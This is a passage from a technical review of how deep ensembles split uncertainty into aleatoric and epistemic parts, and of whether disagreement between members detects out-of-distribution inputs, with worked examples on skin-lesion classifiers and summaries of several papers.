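Wimmer and colleagues are wrong that mutual information violates the spread axiom. Spreading belief around the same average leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the aleatoric part, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it rises. Their example moves from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief. This doesn't test the axiom, because the average changes from 0.70 to 0.50, and mutual information rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

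The ignorance axiom also conflicts with the strict version of the spread axiom. The uniform belief can be spread out by moving each possible chance of heads to 1 with a probability equal to that chance, and otherwise to 0. A chance of 0.3, for example, moves to 1 three times in ten and to 0 seven times in ten, so its average is still 0.3. This leaves half the belief at 1 and half at 0, which is the belief that the coin always lands the same way. The strict spread axiom requires this belief to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, but the ignorance axiom allows no belief to have more than the uniform one.

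One solution is to deny that a uniform distribution represents ignorance. It could equally describe the beliefs of someone who knows that a factory makes coins of every bias in equal numbers and has picked one at random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss this weakness of probability distributions. A set of candidates grows when knowledge is lost, but probabilities must sum to one, so raising one lowers others. Wimmer and colleagues raise the same doubt and suggest that the problem may call for a different representation of ignorance rather than a different formula.

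Mutual information violates the location axiom, as the last two rows of the table show. Both beliefs cover a range of 0.4, but the one closer to certainty has the higher score. Alamri and colleagues reply that this follows from using log loss. Under log loss, a change from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly matters, but a change from 0.98 to 0.99 matters more because it halves the probability of the other outcome. With squared loss, the two changes count equally and the measure becomes variance, which is 0.013 for both beliefs. The location axiom is therefore a preference for one kind of loss over another, and someone who cares about rare outcomes has reason to reject it.

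### Mutual information as expected regret

Regret is a predictor's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Suppose you forecast a 50% chance of heads for a coin whose true chance is 90%. Your expected log loss is 0.693 nats, the best predictor's is 0.325, and your regret is 0.368. If the true chance were 50%, your regret would be zero.

You don't know the true chance, but you can average the regret over your beliefs. This average is 0.193 nats for the uniform belief and 0.693 for the belief that the coin always lands the same way. These are the two values that seemed to be in the wrong order. Someone with the uniform belief would often still be unsure about the next toss after learning the exact bias, so not knowing the bias adds less to their expected loss.

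The same reasoning works for an ensemble if, as in the recipe of Hofman and colleagues, each member is equally likely to be right. The expected regret of the averaged prediction is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big[ -\sum_k p_{m,k} \ln \bar p_k \;-\; H(p_m) \Big] = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = I$$

The first term in the brackets is the loss of the averaged prediction when member $m$ is right, and the second is the lowest possible loss. Alamri and colleagues prove this result and extend it to other losses, several of which give the alternative measures described earlier. They think researchers should choose the loss first and derive the measure from it, which removes the need to argue over axioms.

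This is a good answer to the objection that mutual information has no clear meaning, but it holds only if the members' predictions are a fair sample of what the truth might be. If five members all give an input a melanoma probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.1, the regret is 1.76 nats but the mutual information is zero.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

If mean member entropy and mutual information measured different things, they should often rank inputs differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), using twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, including deep ensembles. For every method, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means both put the images in the same order and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, the correlation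 was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods.

The true quantities might be correlated as well. Ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so models have less chance to learn about them, and an ambiguous picture can easily be high in both kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by comparing how much human annotators disagreed about each picture with the models' epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute the rest of the correlation between the estimates to the formulas.

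That limit may be too low. A few annotators give only a rough measure of a picture's ambiguity, and noise in a measurement usually weakens its correlations. Some correlation also comes from the arithmetic, because a confident averaged prediction forces both the aleatoric and epistemic parts to be small, and most familiar pictures get confident predictions. Still, both effects would have to be large to raise 0.45 to 0.78 or more.

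Mucsányi and colleagues also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary uncertainty of a single network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis score was the best of 18 methods at detecting corrupted pictures and had almost no correlation with the annotators' disagreement. However, it had an unfair advantage because it was the only method trained to detect corruptions of the same severity, and its lead disappeared on stronger ones. The corrupted pictures also showed familiar classes, so many benchmarks would count them as in-distribution.

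Wimmer and colleagues found related problems in smaller experiments. When they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available data, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases, although the randomness in the data had not changed. When they shrank the training and test images to about 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. When they gave irregular polygons, which were OOD, to a deep ensemble trained to classify rectangles, both estimates rose, whereas with the Laplace approximation almost only the epistemic estimate did.

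These results fit the explanation that mean member entropy is an estimate of the true randomness, and that it changes with the model's knowledge. For example, with a uniform belief about a coin's bias, the aleatoric part is 0.50 nats, but the coin's actual entropy could be anything from 0 to 0.69 nats. Wimmer and colleagues therefore doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. A learner with no knowledge should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, addition leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even when the outcome is random.

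### Errors that all the members share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in their position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, that ensembles also miss much of the epistemic uncertainty. Prediction errors can come from variance, where predictions change from one training run to another, or from bias, where they are wrong in the same way every time. Disagreement between ensemble members can detect only variance.

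They demonstrated this with networks that predict a number and the variance of the noise around it. The true curve oscillated rapidly with little noise on the left, and was smooth with a lot of noise on the right. The networks' regularisation, which favours simple functions, made all the ensemble members smooth over the oscillations on the left. Because the members agreed there, the epistemic estimate was low. Their predicted noise variance also included their shared errors, so the aleatoric estimate was too high.

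Suppose the true noise variance at some point is 0.0016 and every member's prediction is off by 0.5. A network that learns to predict its own squared error will output a variance of 0.5² + 0.0016, or about 0.25. That is more than 150 times the true noise variance, and all the excess comes from lack of knowledge.

The ensemble also missed the variance between datasets. Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 simulated datasets and compared the spread of all their predictions with that of an ordinary ten-member ensemble, which captured only the variation between random seeds. This omission may be small for image classifiers, since *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* found that the random seed contributed more variance than the data on every task it tested. Bias is a greater concern for OOD detection, because members trained on the same data may all mistake an unfamiliar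 disease for eczema.

Alamri and colleagues agree that mutual information leaves out bias, but they don't consider this a defect. Measuring bias requires knowing the truth, so they leave it to outside evaluation and don't count it as a form of uncertainty. The disagreement is largely about terminology, since both groups accept that nobody can calculate the shared error from the members' predictions alone.

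Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. That is usually sensible, but Young proved that the estimates aren't always lower bounds. In linear models with more parameters than data points, the variance of the ensemble's predictions outside the data is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. If that scale is twice what a Bayesian would consider plausible for the true weights, the ensemble's variance is four times the correct value. If it is half, the variance is a quarter of the correct value.

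### Checking the split with second opinions

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which the two estimates have a guaranteed meaning. It starts from ordinary calibration. For example, if a calibrated model looks at X-rays from many patients and gives each patient a 50% chance of needing a cast, half of them will need one. But this would be true whether every X-ray was ambiguous or half the patients clearly needed a cast and half clearly didn't.

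Higher-order calibration applies the same test to the whole second-order distribution. Three of five members might give melanoma a probability of 0.99 while the other two give it 0.01. The ensemble is higher-order calibrated on all the photographs that get these predictions if the true probability of melanoma is 0.99 for 60% of them and 0.01 for the other 40%. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that mean member entropy then equals the group's average true entropy, and that mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the photographs' true probabilities from the group's mean. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data arise.

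Checking the split requires more than one independent label for each input. If the split is right in the melanoma example, two independent labels for the same photograph will differ only about 2% of the time. If all the photographs are instead ambiguous, with a melanoma probability of 0.598, the labels will differ about 48% of the time. One label per photograph can't distinguish the two situations, because 59.8% of the labels are "melanoma" in both.

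A clinic can easily collect a second label by asking another doctor when the label is an opinion, but nobody can collect a second label for an outcome that happens only once, such as whether a patient recovers. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two labels per input are enough for a version of the split based on squared error, but that the entropy version may need more. The data their correction method requires also grows with the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels per input. With two labels, there are 64 combinations for eight diseases and a million for ImageNet's thousand classes.

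The guarantee holds on average over inputs from the distribution used for the check. It doesn't apply to individual photographs or to photographs from another distribution. An ensemble could pass the check on every familiar skin disease, and its members could still confidently agree on a diagnosis when shown a photograph of a carpet.

### What a warning signal needs

An OOD detector only has to rank inputs, so it can work without a sound division of uncertainty into two parts. High mutual information is also meaningful without any assumption that the members' beliefs are right. For any true distribution $p^*$,

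$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, p^*) = I + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p^*)$$

Alamri and colleagues derive a general form of this equation. The last term can't be negative, so the members' average divergence from the truth is at least as large as their mutual information. If members confidently contradict one another, some of them must be wrong, whatever the input. Their average may still be right. For example, three members at 0.99 and two at 0.01 average about 0.6, which could be the correct probability for an ambiguous mole.

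Low mutual information does not give a corresponding guarantee, because the last term can be large even when the mutual information is zero. This undermines the main reason to use the split for detection, which was that low mutual information would identify the ambiguous but familiar inputs that entropy wrongly flags. The clinic could use second opinions to check whether this works for familiar moles. But to apply the result to a new photograph, it would first have to know that the photograph was familiar, which is what the detector was meant to determine.

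## Would a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty detect novel inputs?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if everyone agreed on a definition of epistemic uncertainty and a classifier's could be calculated exactly, it would fail to detect novel inputs, because doubt about an input's label is different from doubt about where the input came from. Kendall and Gal had expected epistemic uncertainty to detect situations that a model had never seen, in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017).

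They illustrate the difference with ordinary confidence scores. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks was about as confident that pictures of dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Familiar pictures can also look novel by this measure. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so their labels are uncertain, and confidence scores distinguished them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

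### The argument from unlimited data

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to ignore pictures that are merely ambiguous. Li and colleagues respond by imagining a training set that grows without limit while its source stays the same:

1. With unlimited data, the posterior settles on a single setting of the model's parameters.
2. With only one setting left, epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input.
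3. OOD inputs still exist. An airplane is still OOD for a classifier of cats and dogs.
4. Epistemic uncertainty and novelty must therefore be different quantities.

They also tested OOD detection as the training set grew. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, trained only a final linear layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used the Laplace approximation for the posterior. As they added data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was about as good as detection with a single best-fitting setting of the weights.

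This experiment doesn't show that mutual information stops working. A single network with fixed weights has no mutual information, so comparing against one requires a different score. Li and colleagues plotted the top probability of the averaged prediction. As the posterior narrows, that prediction approaches the single network's, whether or not mutual information still ranks inputs well.

Mutual information can keep ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones with any finite amount of data. When the data identify the parameters, it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for both kinds of input, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If a familiar input scores 0.01 nats and an unfamiliar one 0.05 after 1,000 examples, they score about 0.0001 and 0.0005 after 100,000. The AUROC is the same, and the scores become equal only with infinite data. So the argument shows that the two quantities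 differ, but not that more data must make disagreement a worse detector.

Results for real ensembles are mixed. In Fellaji and Pennerath's experiment, more data helped wide networks detect OOD inputs but did not help some narrow ones.

### When more data leave the answer open

The first premise requires the training data to determine the model's behaviour even in regions they don't cover. In the small classifier described earlier, the second input was the brightness of a corner that was black in every training photograph. Training on a million more such photographs would leave the weight on that input unchanged, so five members with different starting weights would still disagree about a photograph with a bright corner.

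If the corner's brightness varied even slightly during training, unlimited data would determine that weight too. The ensemble members would then make the same predictions at every brightness, however far outside the training range, because a linear model fitted within that range extends beyond it in only one way.

D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the range of the training data may persist no matter how much data is collected, and they question whether "epistemic" is the right word for it. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) calls this kind "out-of-distribution uncertainty" and the kind due to a finite sample "statistical uncertainty". *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that mutual information goes to zero if the model can represent the true process and its parameters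 converge to the correct values, but notes that it can stay large on OOD inputs where the data don't constrain the predictions.

Whether it stays large depends on the prior. Even the Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, the ideal case described earlier, would eventually become certain everywhere. Its functions are so smooth that exact knowledge of one over any interval determines the rest. With a length scale of 1 and a prior variance of 1, suppose you know a function's value and its first $n-1$ derivatives at one point. The remaining variance at distance $d$ is

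$$\sigma^2(d) = e^{-d^2} \sum_{k=n}^{\infty} \frac{d^{2k}}{k!}$$

At a distance of 3, the remaining variance is 0.9999 if you know only the value, 0.41 if you also know the first nine derivatives, and 0.001 if you know the first nineteen. Estimating a nineteenth derivative from noisy observations would take an impractical amount of data, so in practice the process stays uncertain at that distance.

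Deep ensembles also seem to be far from the limit, since the random seed still has a large effect on networks trained on ImageNet.

A weaker version of Li and colleagues' argument does not need the first premise. Suppose one training photograph in 1,000 shows a child with an unusual mark, and the clinic wants to detect a batch of photographs that all show such children. As in the example based on Young's work, the mutual information for these photographs would be almost zero after 10,000 training photographs. This low value is correct, because the model has learned what the mark means. But it would not help the clinic detect the batch, even though such photographs are a thousand times as common there as in the training data.

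### The best possible detector

This factor of a thousand is a density ratio, the score that an ideal OOD detector would use. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests. If $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ is the density of in-distribution inputs and $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ that of OOD inputs, the optimal score is

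$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

For any permitted rate of false alarms, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios catches the most OOD inputs. Suppose a skin classifier receives three kinds of photograph:

| Kind of photograph | Share of familiar inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture of skin | 80% | 10% | 0.125 |
| Blurred picture of skin | 15% | 30% | 2 |
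| Fabric texture | 5% | 60% | 12 |

If the two sources send the same number of photographs, the ratio is the number of OOD inputs caught per false alarm. If the clinic tolerates false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, it should flag only the textures, which catches 60% of the OOD inputs. If it tolerates 20%, it should also flag the blurred pictures, which raises the share caught to 90%. The ratio's AUROC is 0.89, and no score based on these three kinds of photograph can beat it, because both sources produce all three.

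The calculation doesn't involve the diagnoses or the loss. Retraining the classifier to predict patients' ages from the same photographs would change its epistemic uncertainty but not the ratio.

The ratio depends on the OOD distribution, which developers rarely know. The density of the training data alone isn't enough. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which is 55 at $x = 3$ and 0.0003 at $x = -3$, although the two points are equally rare in the training data. Ranking inputs by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for ranking them by rarity in the training data.

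Rarity is the best score only when OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space, because the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the OOD density, is then constant. The ideal Gaussian process suits this case because its variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data.

### An example where every score is exact

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem to compare exact scores. They knew the true curve, the noise and the density of the training data, and their Bayesian model could represent the true curve. The curve oscillated rapidly with little noise on the left, training data were very scarce around the middle, and the noise was large on the right.

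The model's expected squared error was highest in the noisy region, its regret was highest where the fitted curve was wrong, and the density ratio was highest where training data were scarce. The 20% of inputs with the highest expected error overlapped by at most 2% with the 20% that had the highest density ratio. For both regret and exact mutual information, the overlap with the density ratio was at most about half.

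Mutual information differs from the density ratio here partly because it depends on the noise. In this model it is

$$I(x) = \frac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{v(x)}{\sigma^2(x)}\right)$$

where $v$ is the model's remaining variance about the curve and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $v$ is 0.1, the mutual information is 2.31 nats at the left edge, where the noise variance is 0.001, but only 0.01 nats at the right edge, where it is 4. The model knows equally little about the curve in both places, but an observation on the right would reveal much less.

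### Do methods that find regret also find OOD inputs?

The same researchers also tested fourteen uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Regret depends on the true probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't provide, so the researchers estimated them from CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

Each method was scored by accepting pictures in order of increasing epistemic uncertainty, calculating the mean regret of the accepted pictures after each one, and averaging those means. The result was rescaled so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 is the expected result of a random order. For example, accepting four pictures with regrets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in that order gives means of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, which average 0.11. A random order has an expected average of 0.30. Swapping the last two pictures raises the average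 from 0.11 to 0.17, which gives a rescaled score of 0.31.

The table shows four of the methods, with their ranks among the fourteen in brackets. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), from Mukhoti and colleagues, measures how common an input's features were in training. Evidential networks output a second-order distribution directly, and SWAG samples weights from around the end of one training run.

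| Method | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | Regret score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.246 (2) |

Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between how well a method found regret and how well it detected OOD inputs was only 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD ones. The result varied with the loss and the data. DCIC is a suite of image collections from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, and APPA-REAL is a set of face images with several people's guesses of each person's age.

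| Data | Loss | Correlation, near-OOD | Correlation, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Log | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10H | Brier | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10H | Zero-one | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| DCIC (median) | Log | Not tested | 0.21 |
| APPA-REAL | Absolute error | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The DCIC median covers the five collections whose regret rankings were stable between training runs. The correlations it summarizes range from −0.05 to 0.52. On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93, so random variation in training doesn't explain the low figures. But with only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65, so the evidence rules out close agreement but not a moderate link.

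A method can also get a good regret score while its predictions have high regret. Evidential networks ranked their own regrets best, but the pictures they accepted had the highest average regret of all fourteen methods, about six times that of the deep ensemble. For the deep ensemble, mean member entropy ranked regrets slightly better than mutual information (0.450 against 0.478), even though mutual information is the part meant to estimate regret.

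Uncertainty scores can miss much of the information about novelty in a network's features. In the faces example, the near-OOD images were drawings, dolls and animals, for which no human age exists. The fourteen methods all used features from the same network and detected these images with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.675. A simple classifier trained on those features to distinguish the near-OOD images from the in-distribution ones reached 0.98. Such a classifier estimates the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density. If it trains on equal numbers of both kinds of image and gives an image a 90% probability of being OOD, its estimate of the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

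The classifier was trained on examples of the OOD images, which a real detector usually isn't. It also learned partly from the style of the source, since a similar classifier distinguished ordinary faces from that source with an AUROC of 0.94.

Even examples of the OOD images don't help if the features lack the necessary information. When Li and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the features of a very large vision model, its AUROC for new ImageNet classes was still below 0.95.

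### Novel or unreliable?

A clinic may not care where a photograph came from if the diagnosis is right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should detect the model's errors, and that researchers have used novelty only as a substitute for error. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier got 94% of ordinary pictures right and 80% of moderately brightened ones. A detector that flagged every brightened picture would reject four correct answers for each mistake it caught.

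Perfect novelty detection also misses errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the known source of each test picture. In tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The share would be much lower if new classes were rare. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show new classes, a classifier that is 94% accurate on the rest gets all 10 wrong, along with about 59 of the others. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the 10 errors on new classes.

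The following photographs show how the aims differ. Risk here means the expected log loss, in nats.

| Photograph | Melanoma probability, predicted and true | Risk | Regret | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous mole | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | Low |
| Clear melanoma | 0.55 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Low |
| Clear melanoma, taken with a new type of camera | 0.99 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | High |

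Each of the three scores puts a different photograph first, and each suits a different purpose:

- **Finding inputs from another source** calls for the density ratio.
- **Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong** calls for the risk, which ensemble entropy estimates under log loss.
- **Finding predictions that a better-informed model could improve** calls for the regret, which mutual information estimates under log loss.

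Choosing photographs to label requires another score, the expected fall in the model's error after retraining. On the DCIC collections, labelling the photographs with the highest true regret helped no more than labelling random photographs. If the goal is instead to learn about the model's parameters, mutual information is the best score for choosing a single photograph to label.

A classifier is always wrong about an input from a new class, because none of its possible answers is right. A perfect error detector would therefore flag every photograph of a carpet. But ensemble entropy and mutual information are computed only over the known labels, so both are low if every member confidently calls the carpet a melanoma.

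Detecting novelty can conflict with making good predictions when familiar classes appear in a new setting. Li and colleagues point out that developers design image classifiers to give the same answer despite changes in position, lighting or style, so a successful classifier's output shows little sign of those changes. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a collection of other images. The network became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

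Flagging novel inputs can still be useful when a model handles them correctly, because developers can measure an error detector's performance only on inputs with known labels, and the results may not apply to other inputs. If a clinic begins to receive photographs from a new country, a novelty alarm would give it a reason to collect some labels and test the classifier again, even if every diagnosis so far had been right.

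## Can ensembles be built to disagree where they should?

The training loss of an ordinary deep ensemble covers only the training data, so whether its members disagree on unfamiliar inputs is left to chance. Researchers have tried to make that disagreement more dependable by preserving random differences between members, rewarding them for disagreeing on unlabelled inputs, and pushing them to use different features. Another approach is to measure how far an input is from the training data instead of using disagreement.

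### Random functions that training can't remove

In the earlier example of a classifier whose training photographs all had a black corner, weight decay removed the disagreement by shrinking the corner's weight to zero in every member. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by leaving part of each member untrained. Member $k$ is the sum of two networks:

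$$f_k(x) = g_k(x) + \beta\, p_k(x)$$

The prior function $p_k$ is a network with fixed random weights, $g_k$ is a trainable network, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the random part. Training adjusts $g_k$ until the sum $g_k + \beta p_k$ fits the data, so the members agree on the training data. Nothing forces $g_k$ to cancel $p_k$ away from that data, so the random differences between members remain there.

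Suppose the prior functions of five members give the corner's brightness fixed weights of 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3. Weight decay shrinks each member's trainable weight to zero but does not change the fixed one. A photograph with a bright corner therefore has a mutual information of 0.25 nats, as it did without weight decay.

For linear models with normally distributed noise, the method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each member also trains on labels with fresh noise added. For example, a model might have a single weight, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation $y$ at $x = 1$ with a noise variance of 1. Each member draws a fixed weight $\tilde w$ and a noisy label $\tilde y$, then trains a second weight $v$ to minimise $(\tilde y - \tilde w - v)^2 + v^2$. The solution is $v = (\tilde y - \tilde w)/2$, so the member's total weight is $(\tilde y + \tilde w)/2$.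 Across members, the total weight has a mean of $y/2$ and a variance of 0.5, the same as the posterior's.

Deep networks have no such guarantee. Osband and colleagues tested deep ensembles on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In one family of tasks, the program had to make up to 60 correct choices in a row, each with a small penalty, to reach the only reward. The members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even in situations absent from their training data, which gives the program no reason to explore. Only the ensembles with prior functions performed well on long sequences. This suggests that prior functions preserve disagreement where data are missing, but the experiment didn't test OOD detection.

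Prior functions help only where the data don't determine the answer. The five linear classifiers from earlier were trained on harmless moles at (−1, 0) and melanomas at (1, 0), and each needs a large positive weight on $x_1$ to fit the data. All five therefore still confidently agree about (20, 0), whatever the value of $\beta$. They also agreed about (20, 20), but making the random weights on $x_2$ five times as large would change one member's vote there and raise the mutual information from practically zero to 0.50 nats.

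### Members that repel one another

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, let the members interact during training. Each step moves a member's weights towards a better fit and away from the weights of the other members:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left[\nabla \ln p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size and $k(w_i, w_j) = e^{-\|w_i - w_j\|^2/h}$ measures how similar two members are. With one weight per member and $h = 1$, members at 0 and 1 push each other apart with a force of 0.54. For members at 0 and 3, the force is only 0.0007. Repulsion therefore acts mainly on members with nearly the same weights.

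As the number of members grows without limit, their distribution approaches the exact posterior. This addresses the objection that deep ensembles aren't Bayesian, but it doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will detect out-of-distribution inputs. D'Angelo and Henning showed that an exact posterior can produce confident predictions far from the training data if the prior is unsuitable.

Networks with different weights can also compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin tried a second version that pushes the members' outputs apart. Other researchers push apart the members' internal features or the gradients of their outputs, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

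The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary ensemble and for one version with repelled outputs.

| Training data | OOD data | Score | Ordinary ensemble | Repelled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | Disagreement | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | Ensemble entropy | 0.958 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Disagreement | 0.736 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Ensemble entropy | 0.843 | 0.791 |

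Repulsion made disagreement a better detector on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, it worsened entropy by more than it improved disagreement, and the ordinary ensemble's entropy was still the best score. Accuracy also fell from 85.6% to 84.9%. For the clothing classifier, an ensemble whose members used different training settings reached 0.981 with disagreement, without repulsion.

One likely reason for the modest gains is that the method trains members to give different outputs on batches of training images, where they should agree. It relies on that difference carrying over to unfamiliar images.

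### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled inputs

A more direct method is to include unfamiliar inputs in training and reward the members for disagreeing about them. These inputs don't need labels. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the first member normally. The second member minimises its ordinary training loss plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the penalty is

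$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two members' probabilities of melanoma. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels, one drawn from each prediction, would differ. If the first member gives an unlabelled photograph a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 3.92 when the second also gives 0.99, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 0.02 when it gives 0.01. The second member therefore does best by confidently contradicting the first. If the first member gives 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second predicts, so hesitant predictions provide no incentive to disagree.

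This can keep the members from all relying on the same shortcut. Suppose every melanoma in the training data appears beside a ruler, and the first member has learned to look for rulers. Some unlabelled photographs show a harmless mole with a ruler or a melanoma without one. The second member can contradict the first on those photographs, and still fit the training data, by looking at the mole itself. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which two features predict the label equally well in the training data but appear in other combinations in the unlabelled inputs.

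They then trained ensembles of four networks on five of CIFAR-10's classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested on CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble gave many of the CIFAR-100 pictures a top probability above 0.9, whereas the new ensemble gave most of them one below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar classes fell only slightly, from 92% to 91.2%. The test shows less overconfidence on unfamiliar pictures, but without an AUROC it doesn't show how well the scores separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

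Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train the members to make statistically independent predictions across the unlabelled inputs, because a member and its exact opposite disagree on every input but use the same features. The members share most of one network and have separate final layers. The training loss penalises the mutual information between two members' predicted labels, which differs from the disagreement score for a single input. If each member predicts melanoma for half the inputs, this penalty is 0.69 nats when two members always agree or always disagree, and zero when they are independent.

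The researchers wanted to find one member that works in a new setting, not to detect OOD inputs. In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures had water behind it and every landbird had land. They trained two members and used a few labelled pictures to choose the better one. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the chosen member was 82.4% accurate, compared with 36.0% for a member chosen the same way from an ordinary ensemble. Both members of the ordinary ensemble had evidently relied on the background, despite their different random starts.

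### Learning from a batch that contains the novelty

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, designed their method for detection. They imagine a hospital that collects a week's unlabelled X-rays, some of which may show a new disease. The method has four steps:

1. Start from a classifier trained on the labelled data.
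2. Make several copies and choose a different known class for each.
3. Give every picture in the unlabelled batch that copy's class as a false label, and continue training on the labelled data and the batch together.
4. Stop when accuracy on separate familiar pictures is highest.

Suppose one copy's false label is "eczema" and another's is "melanoma". A familiar mole in the batch resembles many correctly labelled moles, so both copies still classify it correctly at first. The new disease has no correctly labelled examples to counteract the false labels, so one copy soon learns to label it eczema and the other melanoma. Training has to stop early because the copies would eventually memorise the false labels of familiar pictures too. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size.

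The table compares AUROCs for this method, an ordinary ensemble, and a single classifier trained to tell the labelled pictures from the unlabelled batch. In the near-OOD tests, half the classes were new.

| Test | Ordinary ensemble | Labelled-or-unlabelled classifier | Ensemble with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD (three tests) | 0.84 to 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| House numbers, near-OOD | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
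| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The gain was largest for CIFAR-10. At a threshold that catches 95% of pictures from new classes, the false alarm rate on familiar pictures fell from 61% to 43%, which is still high. The single classifier did just as well on far-OOD data, so disagreement mainly helped with the harder near-OOD pictures.

These conditions were favourable because half the pictures in the unlabelled batch were OOD and the test pictures were new examples of the same kinds. Țifrea and colleagues report that the method also works when OOD pictures are much rarer.

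### Why the unlabelled inputs must resemble the novelty

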